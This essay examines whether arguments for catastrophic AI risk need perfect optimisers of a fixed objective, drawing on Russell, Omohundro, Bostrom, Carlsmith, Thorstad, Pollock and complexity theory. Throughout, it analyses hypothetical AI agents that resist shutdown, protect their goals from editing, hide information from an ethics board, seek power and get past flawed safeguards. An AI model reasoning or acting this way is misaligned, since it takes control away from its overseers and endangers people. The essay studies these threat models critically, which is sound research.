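# Must AI agents be perfect optimisers of a fixed objective for catastrophic-risk arguments to hold?

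## The risk argument and where it assumes perfect optimisation

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often centre on an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. Usually the agent is very capable, its goal is not quite what people wanted, and it takes power away from people because power helps it reach the goal. Many presentations also assume, as an idealisation from economics and decision theory, that the agent finds the best possible plan for a single objective that never changes. No person plans like that, and there are good reasons to doubt that any machine could. If the argument needs this idealisation, it may have little to do with the systems people actually build, but if the idealisation only makes the argument easier to state, pointing out that it is false does little to weaken the argument.

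### A cure for cancer, as fast as possible

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the whole biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because trials on everyone are the fastest way to find out which compounds work. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) as an example of a proxy objective, a goal that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it. In this case, the system was told to find a cure as quickly as possible when the designers wanted people to stop dying.

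Some vocabulary from decision theory makes it easier to see what the story assumes. The *expected value* (or expected utility) of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over the outcomes, and the utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cancer system scores a cure within a year at 100, a cure after ten years at 10, and no cure at 0. If ordinary clinical trials have an 80% chance of a cure after ten years, and otherwise produce no cure, their expected value is 8. If giving everyone tumours has a 50% chance of a cure within a year, and otherwise produces no cure, its expected value is 50. A *maximiser* is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own objective. With this $U$,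 it gives everyone tumours. The subjects' suffering doesn't lower the score, because $U$ has no term for it.

Curing cancer takes more than one decision, though. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and the standard model for comparing policies is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward $R$ for being in each state, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

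$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cure worth 100 that arrives in ten steps counts for about 35 now, so discounting alone gives the system an incentive to reach it sooner.

A plan or policy is *optimal* if no available alternative has a higher expected value. A plan is *near-optimal* if its expected value is within a stated small amount of the best attainable value, or of that value's upper limit. A computer can find the exact optimal policy for an MDP with a handful of states. For the cancer system, the states would have to describe every laboratory, hospital, government and patient on Earth. The philosopher John Pollock argued that in a world that complex, an optimal plan may not exist or may be impossible to find.

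### Why the agent would want power

The link between an odd goal and a dangerous agent is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have a set of "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, argues that a system with a goal gains from improving its own software and hardware, since the benefits last for the whole of its future. Before it rewrites itself, it has reason to clarify its goals so that later versions go on serving them. It also has reason to protect those goals from tampering and to protect itself, since a chess-playing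 robot, his running example, can't play chess once it is switched off. Finally, it has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

Omohundro's talk introduces expected utility through a theorem from economics, according to which an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A self-improving system would try to remove such flaws if doing so did not take too many resources, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. From this he concludes that it will protect its utility function.

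The argument for self-protection barely relies on perfect optimisation. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later summarised it by saying that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. The goal is to play good chess, not the best chess possible, and the inference is simple enough that his nine-year-old nephew, he reports, had no trouble with it.

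The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the wording that most later writers use. Some instrumental values, he claimed, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps the final goals it has
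- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resources

The cancer system would have reason to stay in operation until it has a cure, keep its engineers from editing its goal, reason better, build better laboratory equipment, and acquire money, computers and human subjects.

Bostrom's thesis is about means that raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, which they can do even if its plans are mediocre. The thesis as he states it doesn't mention an optimum. He also includes qualifications that later summaries tend to drop. An agent might change its own final goals to win the trust of partners, or to save the storage taken up by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever use. He also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs if nobody is around to exploit them, which makes him less confident than Omohundro that capable systems end up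 as textbook maximisers. His most alarming claims, about endless resource acquisition, concern a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can collect resources very easily.

### Carlsmith's version

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned this material into an argument with six premises. Each is conditional on the ones before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

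1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above a trillion dollars in total.
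5. Some of this power-seeking will scale until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at roughly 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the estimate unstable, but the kind of agent that premise 1 describes matters more here than the exact figure. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware cancer system could work out what it would do with ten times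 as many laboratories, and what would happen to its trials if a health ministry tried to shut it down, and it would use the answers to choose its actions.

Carlsmith's list does not include optimality. He says he does not assume that the system is usefully described as maximising expected utility, contains an explicit objective function, keeps the same objectives across circumstances, or plans in everything it does. He also doubts that the behaviour of an arbitrarily capable system with a given agent's objectives is generally well defined. He requires only that the system come close enough to choosing actions by their modelled consequences that observers can predict its behaviour on that basis.

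Carlsmith thinks this is enough because, if a system is already planning towards a bad objective and its model of the world is good enough to show that power would help, it would have to overlook that option repeatedly to avoid seeking power. He allows that training might produce such a habit, but it strikes him as "a delicate dance". He compares this with people, who are not maximisers. Most people will never devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor and the effort is huge, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

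Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness here. If "planning" and "awareness" are defined loosely enough to fit a great many systems, we may no longer be able to predict from them that a system will seek power when power would help. A maximiser takes every useful opportunity by definition. If we don't assume the agent is a maximiser, we need another reason to expect it to seek power, and instrumental convergence becomes, as Carlsmith says, an empirical claim rather than a conceptual one.

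Some risk arguments do not involve a maximising agent. A person might use an AI system to build a weapon, or companies and governments under competitive pressure might hand over one decision after another to machines until people have little influence left. Neither scenario requires the machines to optimise anything perfectly or to have goals of their own.

### Three assumptions that often travel together

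A "perfect optimiser of a fixed objective" finds the best plan, never changes its objective and, though this is usually left unstated, pursues that objective without limit. These three assumptions play different roles in the cancer story.

Russell's system induces tumours because that is the *fastest* way to a cure. If we assume the system is a maximiser and the tumour plan ranks first, we can predict that it will carry out that plan without knowing how it searches for plans. Without that assumption the prediction is weaker, and how much weaker depends on the other plans. Suppose the system can think of a thousand plans, and the fifty fastest all involve experiments on people who have not agreed to them. A system that settles for the twentieth-fastest is not a perfect optimiser, but it still experiments on people without their consent. If instead only the fastest plan induces tumours and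 the other 999 are humane, a system that settles for the second-fastest avoids the harm. The risk from an imperfect optimiser therefore depends on how common harmful plans are among the plans that score well, and on which of them its search reaches.

The fixed objective matters for how long the risk lasts, but it only has to stay fixed for as long as the plan takes. A system that took up a new objective every morning would never get through weeks of trials. An agent whose objective will change can still have a reason to stop people from changing it. Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity applies to an agent that has a goal about the future now, even if its engineers will rewrite that goal next month. If the cancer system expects an ethics board to amend its instructions, it has a reason today to withhold information from the board.

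Russell's system also uses the entire population as trial subjects, because more subjects always help a little and nothing else counts against using them. A competent trial might need only a few thousand. Thorstad distinguishes two ways in which an agent's values could be this bad. In simplified notation, the agent's utility is $C(x) - D$, where $C(x)$ is the value it places on an amount $x$ of progress towards the cure and $D$ is the penalty it attaches to disempowering humanity. In *catastrophic underweighting*, $D$ is far smaller than it should be. In *rapid swamping*, $D$ may be large, but the agent values its goal so highly that some feasible amount of progress outweighs the penalty. If $D$ is larger than any value $C(x)$ can reach, even a flawless maximiser leaves humanity in charge. Perfect optimisation is therefore not sufficient for the catastrophe, whether or not it is necessary.

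One of these assumptions can also produce another, because an agent that insists on the best plan may pursue even a limited goal without limit. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility, it may keep acquiring resources after the thirty-second paperclip, because it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly. Similarly, the cancer system might be 99.9% sure that its cure works, and another round of tests might raise that to 99.99%. The gain is only 0.0009 of the value of a cure, but if the tests have no downside by the system's own standards and it has no better option, a maximiser runs them, and then runs more. An agent that accepts any result above 99% (a *satisficer*) would already have stopped.

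### Thorstad's three steps

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what agents will do, with the word "implying" in between. Thorstad, writing in June 2026, takes it apart and adds a stronger claim that the catastrophe argument also needs. The result is a ladder:

- **Goal Realization:** several values, power among them, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
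- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He illustrates these gaps with his own case. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, more laboratories could help the cancer system, and it could ask for them without ever being willing to seize every hospital on the planet.

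Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume agents that have goals and optimise them, often by maximising expected utility. He sets that problem aside and argues instead that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all of them to one. He thinks the cancer example is persuasive because people imagine designers hard-coding a bare instruction into a machine that understands nothing else. He tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best available. Told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give all living humans tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

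That exchange is decent evidence that a language model need not interpret an instruction the way Russell's system does. It is weak evidence of how a model would act, because the model only had to answer a question. It had no laboratories and no long task to finish, and it gave up nothing by answering as it did. Thorstad also argues that the power-seeking theorems, mathematical results meant to give instrumental convergence firmer support, fail to establish the top step.

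The dispute about perfect optimisation is about which step of the argument needs which assumption. Goal Realization is a claim about means and ends, so it can be true even if every agent plans badly and changes its mind. Goal Pursuit requires an agent that notices useful means and acts on them. Maximisers do so automatically, and Carlsmith's argument relies on strategically aware planners doing so often enough. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires that the agent has an objective that keeps outweighing everything else it cares about, or that it cares about nothing else.

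## Philosophy and complexity theory: does an optimal plan exist, and can it be found?

John Pollock, who wanted to build an artificial reasoner, thought that researchers on machine planning were wrong to assume that a planner should search for the plan with the highest expected value. In *Against Optimality*, he argued that this makes sense for small, closed problems and almost nowhere else. His usual example of a harder case is a rover exploring a planet it knows little about.

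In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) claimed that nobody can define optimality for plans and, separately, that even if somebody could, it would be unreasonable to require an agent to find an optimal plan. The difference matters for forecasts about AI. The statement "the system will carry out the best plan" predicts nothing if no best plan exists. If one exists but no machine can find it, the statement is a real prediction but will usually be wrong.

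### From actions to plans

In classical decision theory, an agent picks one action at a time from a list. In Pollock's counterexample, the agent has a ton of gold and a ton of silver to deliver with a one-ton truck. The truck could carry both at once, at some risk to its springs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the gold is worth 10 and delivering the silver 6, that each trip costs 1, and that overloading causes damage worth 4 on average. Taking the gold alone is worth 9, taking the silver alone 5, and taking both at once 11. An agent that ranks single actions will overload the truck, although two trips would be worth 14, because taking the gold alone is a good action only if another trip follows it.

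Actions can also interfere with each other. A delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before it delivers a parcel. If it then decides to use a cheap charging station across town, where other jobs will keep it busy all afternoon, it may do better to deliver the parcel first.

Pollock expects planning researchers to answer "Of course. So what?", and they have a good case on this point. The value function $V^{\pi}$ of an MDP already scores a whole policy, so people who work with MDPs don't rank actions in isolation. It is harder to say what a plan must outperform before an agent should adopt it.

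### Why the rankings reverse

An agent can adopt many plans at once, and only some of them conflict. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. It could visit both, but the second delivery would add no value. Suppose the first delivery is worth 12, the walk to office 1 subtracts 2 and the walk to office 2 subtracts 4. Going to office 1 is then worth 10, going to office 2 is worth 8, and going to both is worth only 6. In Pollock's terms, two plans *compete weakly* if merging them gives a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone. The obvious rule for a rational planner is to adopt a plan if and only if no weak competitor has a higher expected value.

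If the two deliveries are the only options, the rule favours office 1. But suppose the robot could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5. Going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, compared with 10 for going to office 1 alone. These plans still compete, because merging them would bring back the wasted delivery, so the rule forbids going to office 1 alone. It also forbids office 2 plus recharging, because office 1 plus recharging is worth 15. If collecting the post is worth 6, then office 2 plus recharging plus the post is worth 19, which beats that plan too. The reversals continue for as long as the robot can think of more useful errands.

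| Errands in the plan | With office 1 | With office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 8 |
| Delivery and recharging | 15 | 13 |
| Delivery, recharging and post | 21 | 19 |

If the robot can always extend its plans like this, every plan has a better competitor, so under the rule, the robot should adopt none of them. Pollock thinks this is absurd and concludes that we can't require a local plan, meaning a plan of limited scope for a particular goal, to be better than all its competitors before an agent adopts it.

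One objection to the argument is that a delivery and a recharge are unrelated, so they don't count as one plan. Pollock replies that the right plan in the gold and silver example also combined two unrelated trips.

A better objection starts from the fact that office 1 is the better choice in every row of the table. The rankings only reverse when the robot compares plans from different rows, which do different amounts of work, so a planner that fixes its list of errands before comparing plans will never encounter a reversal. Pollock answers this too, replying to people who think MDP methods escape his argument that the best plan for a short list of errands may not be part of the best plan for a longer one. Suppose the charging point is next to office 2, so that recharging is worth 8 to a robot that has just been there and 5 to one that has been to office 1. Office 1 is still better for the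 delivery alone (10 against 8), but office 2 is better once the robot also has to recharge (16 against 15).

This is a real problem about where to draw the boundary of a planning problem, and it affects anyone who hopes to plan for parts of the world separately and then combine the plans. It doesn't show that there is no best plan. A robot with an eight-hour shift and a finite set of possible errands has only finitely many ways to fill the shift, and at least one of them is as good as any other. The reversals can go on forever only if the robot can always find extra value, which the office example assumes without argument. Pollock himself says only that there are no optimal plans "if this is always possible".

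### Universal plans

A *universal plan* says what an agent should do in every situation until the end of its existence. No more errands can be added to it, and no agent can follow two different universal plans, so ranking them all by expected value looks plausible at first, as Pollock agrees. He notes that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, considered the idea in 1954 and rejected it because the world is too complex.

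To show how complex a universal plan would be, Pollock imagines an agent that can distinguish only 300 yes-or-no properties of its situation, far fewer than people take into account. The agent could face $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible situations, and the plan needs an instruction for each. He cites an estimate of $10^{78}$ elementary particles in the universe, so the plan would need about a trillion instructions for every particle.

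The argument has now moved from whether an optimal plan exists to whether an agent could find it. There may well be a best universal plan, but Pollock objects that no agent could write it down.

Even as an argument about search, the count proves less than it seems to, because a plan doesn't have to list every situation separately. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, agree that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, but survey methods that avoid listing the states. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee, collects the post and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts (such as whether the robot is holding coffee) give 400 states. But a rule such as "if someone has asked for coffee and you are in the coffee room, get coffee" can cover many states, because it applies however tidy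 the laboratory is. Some algorithms work directly with such rules to build optimal or near-optimal policies. In an extreme case, a thermostat in Pollock's world of 300 properties has a complete policy for $10^{90}$ situations, because its action depends on only one property.

Pollock knew about these shortcuts but thought it "preposterous" that they would let a real agent plan for every situation it might meet. He may well be right, but that is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the count. Some years earlier, in *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) had similarly conjectured that MDP methods would remain unfeasible for complex domains.

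### The slippery blocks

Pollock also gives a puzzle in which the number of states is enormous but the best plan is easy to find. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns 100 dollars. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player gets 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes can pay a dollar to look at the table and see which blocks remain, but not which are greasy.

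The best plan is to push every button once and never look. A first push on any button succeeds with probability

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

so it earns 55 dollars on average, or 53 after the cost of the push. Over 300 blocks this comes to 15,900 dollars.

We can also check that no other plan does better. If the player looks and finds that a block has survived a push, the block must be greasy, and another push is worth 10 dollars minus 2, or 8. If the player pushes the same button again without looking, there is a 45% chance that the block is still there, so the push is worth only 2.50 on average. Since there are as many buttons as chances to push, every repeated push gives up a push on a fresh button, which is worth 53 dollars. Looking costs a dollar and never reveals a better move than pushing a fresh button.

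Pollock reports that everyone he gave the puzzle to found the plan quickly. When he surveyed the decision-theoretic planning programs of the time, none could solve it, and most couldn't represent it. Each block is on or off the table and greasy or clean, which gives $2^{600}$ states, or about $10^{180}$. (He says this exceeds his particle count by 52 orders of magnitude, but his own figures give a difference of 102.) The player can't see the grease, so a program that approaches the puzzle in the standard way has to track probabilities over all those states.

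Pollock concludes that agents should make local plans, because a planner only has to think about the states its chosen plan might lead to. This seems right, but the example also counts against his broader claim. Here an optimal plan exists, people find it in moments, and a few lines of arithmetic prove that it is optimal. The number of states determines how long it would take to check them one by one, but nobody solves the problem that way.

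### When there is no best plan

Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the problem, but a large class of problems have one, including every finite Markov decision process (MDP) with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Discounting keeps values from growing without limit, because if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, no policy can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In an MDP with three states and two actions, only eight policies assign one fixed action to each state. By a standard theorem, the best of these does at least as well, from every starting state, as any policy that uses memory or chance.

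The result extends to some problems with infinitely many situations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, consider environments in which what happens next can depend on the entire history. An optimal policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, the rewards are bounded, and the discount factors have a finite sum. Roughly, discounting makes the distant future almost worthless, and there are only finitely many ways to act in the near future. Any sequence of better and better plans therefore contains plans that agree with each other for longer and longer, and the plan they converge on is worth as much as the limit of their values.

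Without such conditions, an optimum can fail to exist even in a simple game. Suppose an agent can stop on any day, and stopping on day $n$ gives a reward of $n/(n+1)$. Day 1 gives 0.5, day 2 about 0.67 and day 3 0.75. Stopping a day later always gives more, but never stopping gives nothing. The rewards approach 1 without reaching it, so no plan is optimal, and an agent that insists on an optimal plan has none to choose. An agent that accepts a near-optimal plan could stop on day 99, which gives 0.99, within 0.01 of the upper limit.

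The theorem does not apply because the game has infinitely many days and no discount. If we multiply the payment on day $n$ by $0.9^n$, stopping is worth 0.540 on day 2, 0.547 on day 3 and 0.525 on day 4, and stopping on day 3 is optimal.

Now suppose that there is no discount and stopping on day $n$ gives a reward of $n$. Rewards then have no upper limit, and stopping on any day gives a million less than stopping a million days later. So there are no near-optimal plans either. There are still plenty of good plans. For example, an agent that needs a reward of 1,000 can stop on day 1,000.

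Pollock says that an agent's reasoning "may produce better and better master plans without limit", where a master plan combines all the plans an agent has adopted and not yet carried out. This could happen whether or not the expected value of plans has an upper bound. If it has one, there are plans whose value is as close as we like to the lowest such bound. An agent can lack near-optimal plans only if expected value can grow without bound. Pollock doesn't argue that it can, and he doesn't need to in order to conclude that there *may* be no optimal master plan.

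### How hard is it to find one?

Pollock's case against finding optimal plans relies on examples and large numbers, but computer scientists have also proved theorems about the problem. These theorems use terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in the class P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long the program takes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are not in P, but nobody has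 proved it.

For an MDP in which the agent always knows the current state, finding the optimal policy is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is complete for P, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up very much. The size of the problem here includes the number of states, so a method whose running time grows as the square of that number is practical for the coffee robot's 400 states but not for $10^{90}$.

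The rover also can't see under the sand, so it doesn't know the current state. Researchers model this with a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent gets only clues about the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy is then PSPACE-complete. They also considered an agent that can compute for as long as it likes in advance but must then act efficiently. Even this agent most likely can't follow an optimal policy in every case, so it is hard to defend universal plans by imagining a huge computation before launch.

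If the usual beliefs about these classes are right, this result rules out any fast method that finds an exactly optimal policy for *every* partially observable problem. It doesn't imply that any particular problem is hard. For example, the slippery-blocks puzzle is partially observable, and people solve it quickly.

An agent might make the problem easier by considering only short, simple policies. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that this lowers the difficulty, to a class called NP$^{\text{PP}}$, but the problem remains hard in the worst case. Even calculating the expected reward of one small policy is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. This is also awkward for Pollock's alternative to optimisation, in which agents should make any change that raises the expected value of their master plan, because checking whether a change does so can take a lot of computation.

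Even getting close to the optimum can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum. Some of these results are unconditional, and the others hold unless some complexity classes that researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same. Designers can still write a fast program that usually finds good policies, but they can't promise that it will never do badly.

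### Questions no program can settle

The problems so far are solvable in principle, given enough time, but some questions about planning are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every problem, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for the question of whether any plan for a given problem succeeds with a probability above some threshold, say 90%. The corresponding questions about POMDPs that go on forever are also undecidable, with or without discounting. For success probabilities, which don't discount later outcomes, even approximate versions of the question are undecidable.

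A program can list all finite plans, shortest first, and calculate each one's probability of success. If some plan succeeds more than 90% of the time, the program will eventually reach it and can then stop. If there is no such plan, the program runs forever. The theorem rules out any general method for recognising every case in which no good plan exists, but it doesn't prevent an agent from finding a good plan when there is one.

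Discounting makes near-optimal planning easier in principle. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no reward is above 1, everything after the first 88 steps is worth less than 0.001 in total. For a known, finite POMDP, a program can therefore solve the 88-step problem, ignore later steps, and get a policy whose value is within 0.001 of the best. The calculation always finishes, though it could take too long to be practical. Even then, the result may not be precise enough to determine whether the best value is just above a given threshold or exactly equal to it.

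Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, the most idealised agent in this literature. AIXI is defined mathematically and starts with no knowledge of its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that it considers every computable environment it might be in, drops those that conflict with its observations, and chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward. Nobody can run AIXI exactly. The 2012 article claimed that it was at least *limit computable*, which means that a program could make a series of guesses and eventually settle on the right answer, but there might be no way to tell when it had settled.

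Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as originally defined with an endless future, isn't even limit computable. One reason is that actions can be tied. Suppose a program's estimates for two actions are 0.7304 and 0.7303, and a day later they are 0.73035 and 0.73036. If the true values are equal, the lead could keep changing forever, so a program that has to identify the *best* action may never settle on one, even though either would be fine. Accepting any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this. The other reason is how the original definition handles environments that might end, which Leike and Hutter fix by defining the value of a policy differently. With both changes, an $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

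This version still isn't computable in the ordinary sense, because no program can stop with a guarantee that its answer is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. If the agent already knows the probabilities that govern its environment, a program can compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, but an exactly optimal one is still only limit computable. It seems telling that even people designing an ideal agent, without regard to whether it would be practical to run, had to give up exact optimality to get something a program could approach.

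### Choosing among the plans in view

The philosopher Paul Weirich replies to Pollock that even if an agent cannot optimise among all possible plans, it can optimise among the salient ones, meaning those it has in view. He thinks this approach has the advantages of Pollock's alternative without some of its drawbacks, but he also wants decision theory to adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements when optimising over all plans is unrealistic.

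If the office robot has thought of four plans, worth 10, 8, 13 and 15, it should choose the one worth 15. A finite list always has a best member, or several tied for best, so the endless reversals don't arise. If the robot later thinks of collecting the post, it can add that plan to the list and choose again.

This seems to me a good answer to the claim that optimality is *undefined*.

Weirich's sense of optimising replaces "best of all plans" with "best of these plans", which makes sense for any agent with a list of plans. But knowing that an agent optimises in this sense lets us predict much less about what it will do. A robot that has thought of only two terrible plans optimises by choosing the less terrible one. How well it does depends mostly on which plans are on its list, and the instruction to pick the best one doesn't determine that.

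The agent also has to decide when to stop adding to the list. Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, compare this to a general choosing between two colonels. One will produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a riskier one in three hours. If time is short, the general should pick the quick colonel, even though he would prefer the slow colonel's plan if he already had both. When a solution is judged partly by the time spent finding it, checking that it is the best makes it worse. Hansson and Mayer conclude that even an ideal agent with unlimited resources can't guarantee an optimal solution if it would rather use fewer of them.

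So Pollock's claim holds only in a weaker form. Optimality is well defined for a fixed list of plans, and for whole policies in many well-behaved problems. But in a world as complicated as the rover's, an agent will rarely find the best possible plan, and if it did, it would usually have no way to know. We therefore can't predict what a real agent will do just by working out the optimal plan.

### What this means for the risk arguments

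Some threat models (accounts of how a system could cause harm) do depend on the system finding the optimal plan. For example, someone might argue that an AI system will get past any flawed safeguard because the best plan for its goal exploits the flaw. This argument fails in domains where the system can't find the best plan. The flaw might still be easy to find, but showing that takes more evidence than the claim that the system is an optimiser.

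Reassuring arguments can fail in the same way. Even if we prove that the *optimal* policy leaves the off switch alone, we still don't know what an agent that can't compute that policy will do.

The difficulty of finding an optimal plan matters less to a threat model that needs only very good plans. Chess programs beat every human player without having solved chess, because they only have to play better than their opponents. Similarly, a system trying to avoid shutdown doesn't need the best possible plan, just one that works against the people trying to shut it down. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have to search through $10^{90}$ situations to work out that it won't win any games while it is switched off.

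The results about near-optimal policies rule out only a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every problem. They don't defeat this kind of argument, because a dangerous system only needs to find a plan that works in its actual situation, even if it would fail on many other problems. "Very good" should also mean good enough to succeed, rather than close to the optimum. In the stopping game that pays $n$ on day $n$, no plan is close to the optimum, but an agent that needs 1,000 can still get it by stopping on day 1,000.

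None of this shows that real systems will find such plans. A plan can exist but be too hard to find, and the people guarding against it can make it harder to find. But they face a similar problem in ruling such plans out. The theorem by Madani and colleagues implies that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every planning problem, whether some plan has more than, say, a 1% chance of getting past their defences. For a particular system with a small enough set of actions, they may be able to prove that no such plan exists, and the slippery blocks example shows that such a proof can be short when the problem has the right structure.

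## Philosophy of planning: does endless improvement lead to catastrophic behaviour?

Pollock replaces the search for an optimal plan with *locally global planning*, in which an agent makes small plans for particular goals and judges each one by the difference it makes to everything else the agent intends to do. The planning is *non-terminating*, which means that the agent never stops looking for improvements. Since the agent doesn't have to find the best plan, it can keep planning even if there is no best plan.

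Pollock wrote about planetary rovers and delivery trucks and did not discuss catastrophe. Writers on AI risk do not seem to have discussed his theory either, so any implications for dangerous agents are inferences from the theory rather than claims he made.

### How the loop works

The agent starts with an empty master plan, $M$, which will hold all its adopted but unfinished plans. It then repeats these steps:

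1. Propose a change $C$ to the master plan. The change can add plans, delete plans or do both.
2. Estimate the *marginal expected value* of the change. This is the expected value of the changed master plan, written $M \Delta C$, minus the expected value of the current one:

$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M)$$

3. If the difference is positive, make the change. Otherwise leave $M$ as it is.
4. Go back to step 1.

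The agent can't wait for the loop to finish, so whenever it has to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far. Pollock describes the rules of rationality as "rules directing that evolution, not rules for finding a mythical endpoint".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rover starts with an empty plan $M$ worth 0. It thinks of a trip to a crater, worth 60, and adopts it. Photographing a ridge on the way adds 25, and a detour around some loose sand adds 15, so $M$ is now worth 100. A shortcut through the sand would subtract 10, so the rover rejects it and looks for another change to consider.

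Changes that replace one plan with several matter a lot. In the gold and silver example, taking both loads at once is worth 11, the gold alone 9 and the silver alone 5. If an agent has already adopted the overloaded trip, replacing it with the gold trip loses 2 and replacing it with the silver trip loses 6, but replacing it with both separate trips gains 3. A planner that considers only one-for-one swaps will overload the truck, however long it looks. Endless improvement can therefore get stuck well short of the optimum, and where it gets stuck depends on which changes the agent considers at step 1. Pollock only sketches how an agent should choose these changes. In his sketch, the agent makes a crude plan for a goal, looks for flaws in it, and repairs them.

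Step 2 is also hard. In his earlier paper, Pollock guessed that a sophisticated agent might have 1,000 local plans of ten steps each. Calculating the expected value of a 10,000-step plan from scratch is an immense job, so he lets the agent assume that its plans don't affect one another until it finds evidence that they do. If a new plan is worth 6 by itself, the agent provisionally assumes that adding it will raise the master plan's value by 6. The agent counts side effects and lost opportunities towards a plan's value only if it notices them.

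### How this differs from satisficing

Pollock distinguishes his agent, which settles for a "good enough" plan, from the satisficer described by the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer keeps the first plan that reaches its threshold, even if a better one turns up. Pollock's agent will act on any plan that beats doing nothing, but switches if it finds a better one.

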